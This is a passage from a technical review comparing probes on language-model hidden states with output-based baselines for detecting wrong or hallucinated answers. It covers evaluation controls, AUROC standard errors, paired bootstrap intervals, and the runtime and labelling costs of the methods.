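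They also had other models read the finished claims. When the smaller Qwen3 4B read Qwen3 8B's claims, the best result was 0.694, compared with 0.687 from the 8B model's own internals. When Gemma read Qwen's claims, the best result was lower, at 0.643. The signal that survived on open-ended text could therefore be found without the model that wrote the text, though the result depended on which model read it.

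### Controls for a fair comparison

Each of these controls catches a different error:

| Control | Error it catches | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Train an output-based method on the same labels | Crediting the activations with the benefit of training | In Srey and colleagues' tests, the hidden states' lead fell from 0.256 to 0.075 |
| Use the same tokens for both scores | Crediting the activations with a better choice of tokens | For Mistral on TriviaQA, the probe's lead fell from 0.22 to 0.10 in Orgad and colleagues' results |
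| Add a baseline that sees only the text, including its length | Detecting style, or how someone built the dataset | Word similarity reached 0.98 on HaluEval |
| Include question difficulty in the baseline, or compare answers to the same question | Recognising hard questions instead of wrong answers | On Kirin's logic puzzles, an early lead of 0.24 shrank to 0.05 on new puzzles with this baseline |
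| Probe another model's hidden states | Mistaking ordinary reading for self-knowledge | Qwen3 4B matched Qwen3 8B's own internals on the 8B model's claims |
| Test on a different task | Learning the quirks of one dataset | Averaged hidden states fell from 0.797 to 0.640 when the type of question changed |

Conditional probing, which Hewitt and colleagues proposed, can combine the first four controls in a single test. The baseline probe gets the output probabilities, text features and difficulty measures, while the second probe also gets the hidden states at the same tokens, and both use the same labels.

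Other mistakes can hide a real gain. Rathmayr and colleagues found that averaging hidden states over the response beat using the second-to-last token by 0.10 to 0.12, which is more than the hidden states' lead over the ten highest output probabilities in Srey and colleagues' tests. When they accidentally ran the observer at different numerical precisions in training and testing, AUROC dropped by 0.02 to 0.16. Using too many features for the number of labels can also hide a gain, as probably happened with DRIFT on RAGTruth.

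### How large a gap has to be

An AUROC measured on a limited number of answers has a sampling error. For an AUROC of A with m right and n wrong answers, a standard approximation of the standard error is the square root of

[A(1 − A) + (m − 1)(A/(2 − A) − A²) + (n − 1)(2A²/(1 + A) − A²)] / (mn)

With A = 0.75 and 250 answers of each kind, the standard error is about 0.022, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.71 to 0.79. The standard error is 0.049 with 50 answers of each kind and 0.011 with 1,000.

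Suppose a probe has an AUROC of 0.78 and max-softmax has 0.75. If each were tested on a separate set of 500 answers, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.031, so a gap of 0.03 could easily be due to chance. Testing both on the same answers makes the comparison much more precise, because an unusually easy set of answers raises both AUROCs together. If the sampling errors of the two AUROCs have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of the difference falls to about 0.014, and the same gap is just over two standard errors.

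A paired bootstrap estimates this without assuming a correlation:

1. Draw a new sample of the same size from the test questions, with replacement.
2. Compute both AUROCs on that sample and record the difference.
3. Repeat several thousand times, and take the middle 95% of the differences as the interval.

When the data contain several answers to each question, it matters to sample questions rather than answers, because answers to the same question aren't independent. Rathmayr and colleagues compared their best probe with LettuceDetect, a classifier that reads only the text, using 10,000 paired samples of their 2,700 responses. The probe led by 0.030, with an interval from 0.015 to 0.045.

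We can also use the formula to check intervals that look too narrow. Hussain and Kantarcioglu report 0.915 for DRIFT on HaluBench, with an interval from 0.889 to 0.938. That is about what the formula gives for 500 test answers, but they set aside 100 for testing, which should give an interval of roughly 0.86 to 0.97. Either they scored all 500 answers in some other way, or the interval understates the uncertainty.

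Choosing the best of many test results also inflates the reported score. Rathmayr and colleagues scored about 944 configurations on their test set and estimated that picking the best combination of observer and settings had inflated their top AUROC by 0.002. With a test set of only 100 answers, chance can inflate the best result much more.

### Labels and running time

*PARALLAX* includes timings for Llama 3.3 70B on TruthfulQA. They assume that the hidden states are already in memory:

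| Method | Extra time per answer | Memory | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability classifier | 2 ms | 11 MB | 0.615 |
| SAPLMA | 111 ms | 635 MB | 0.751 |
| DRIFT | 1,191 ms | 4,243 MB | 0.729 |
| P(True) | one more pass through the model | – | 0.679 |
| SelfCheckGPT | ten more passes, or about ten minutes | – | 0.558 |

SelfCheckGPT samples ten more answers and checks whether they contradict the first. It used by far the most compute of any method in the table and was the least accurate.

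The timings leave out the pass through the model that produces the hidden states. A model generating its own answer has already computed these states, so using a probe only adds the work of storing and reading them. An outside observer needs a separate pass, which took Rathmayr and colleagues 60 to 198 milliseconds for models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. Their probe took less than half a millisecond. SAPLMA is also a linear probe, so most of its 111 milliseconds is probably software overhead.

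Labels are likely to cost more than computation. Hussain and Kantarcioglu found that about 250 labels were enough for near-peak performance on TruthfulQA, similar to the 128 to 256 that Srey and colleagues found, but the successful probes on RAGTruth used 15,090 human-annotated responses. A probe on a model's own hidden states must also be retrained when the developer replaces the model, and often when the task changes. Observer probes largely avoid retraining when the model is replaced. Output probabilities need no labels to rank answers, and Plaut and colleagues needed only 20 labels to choose a threshold.
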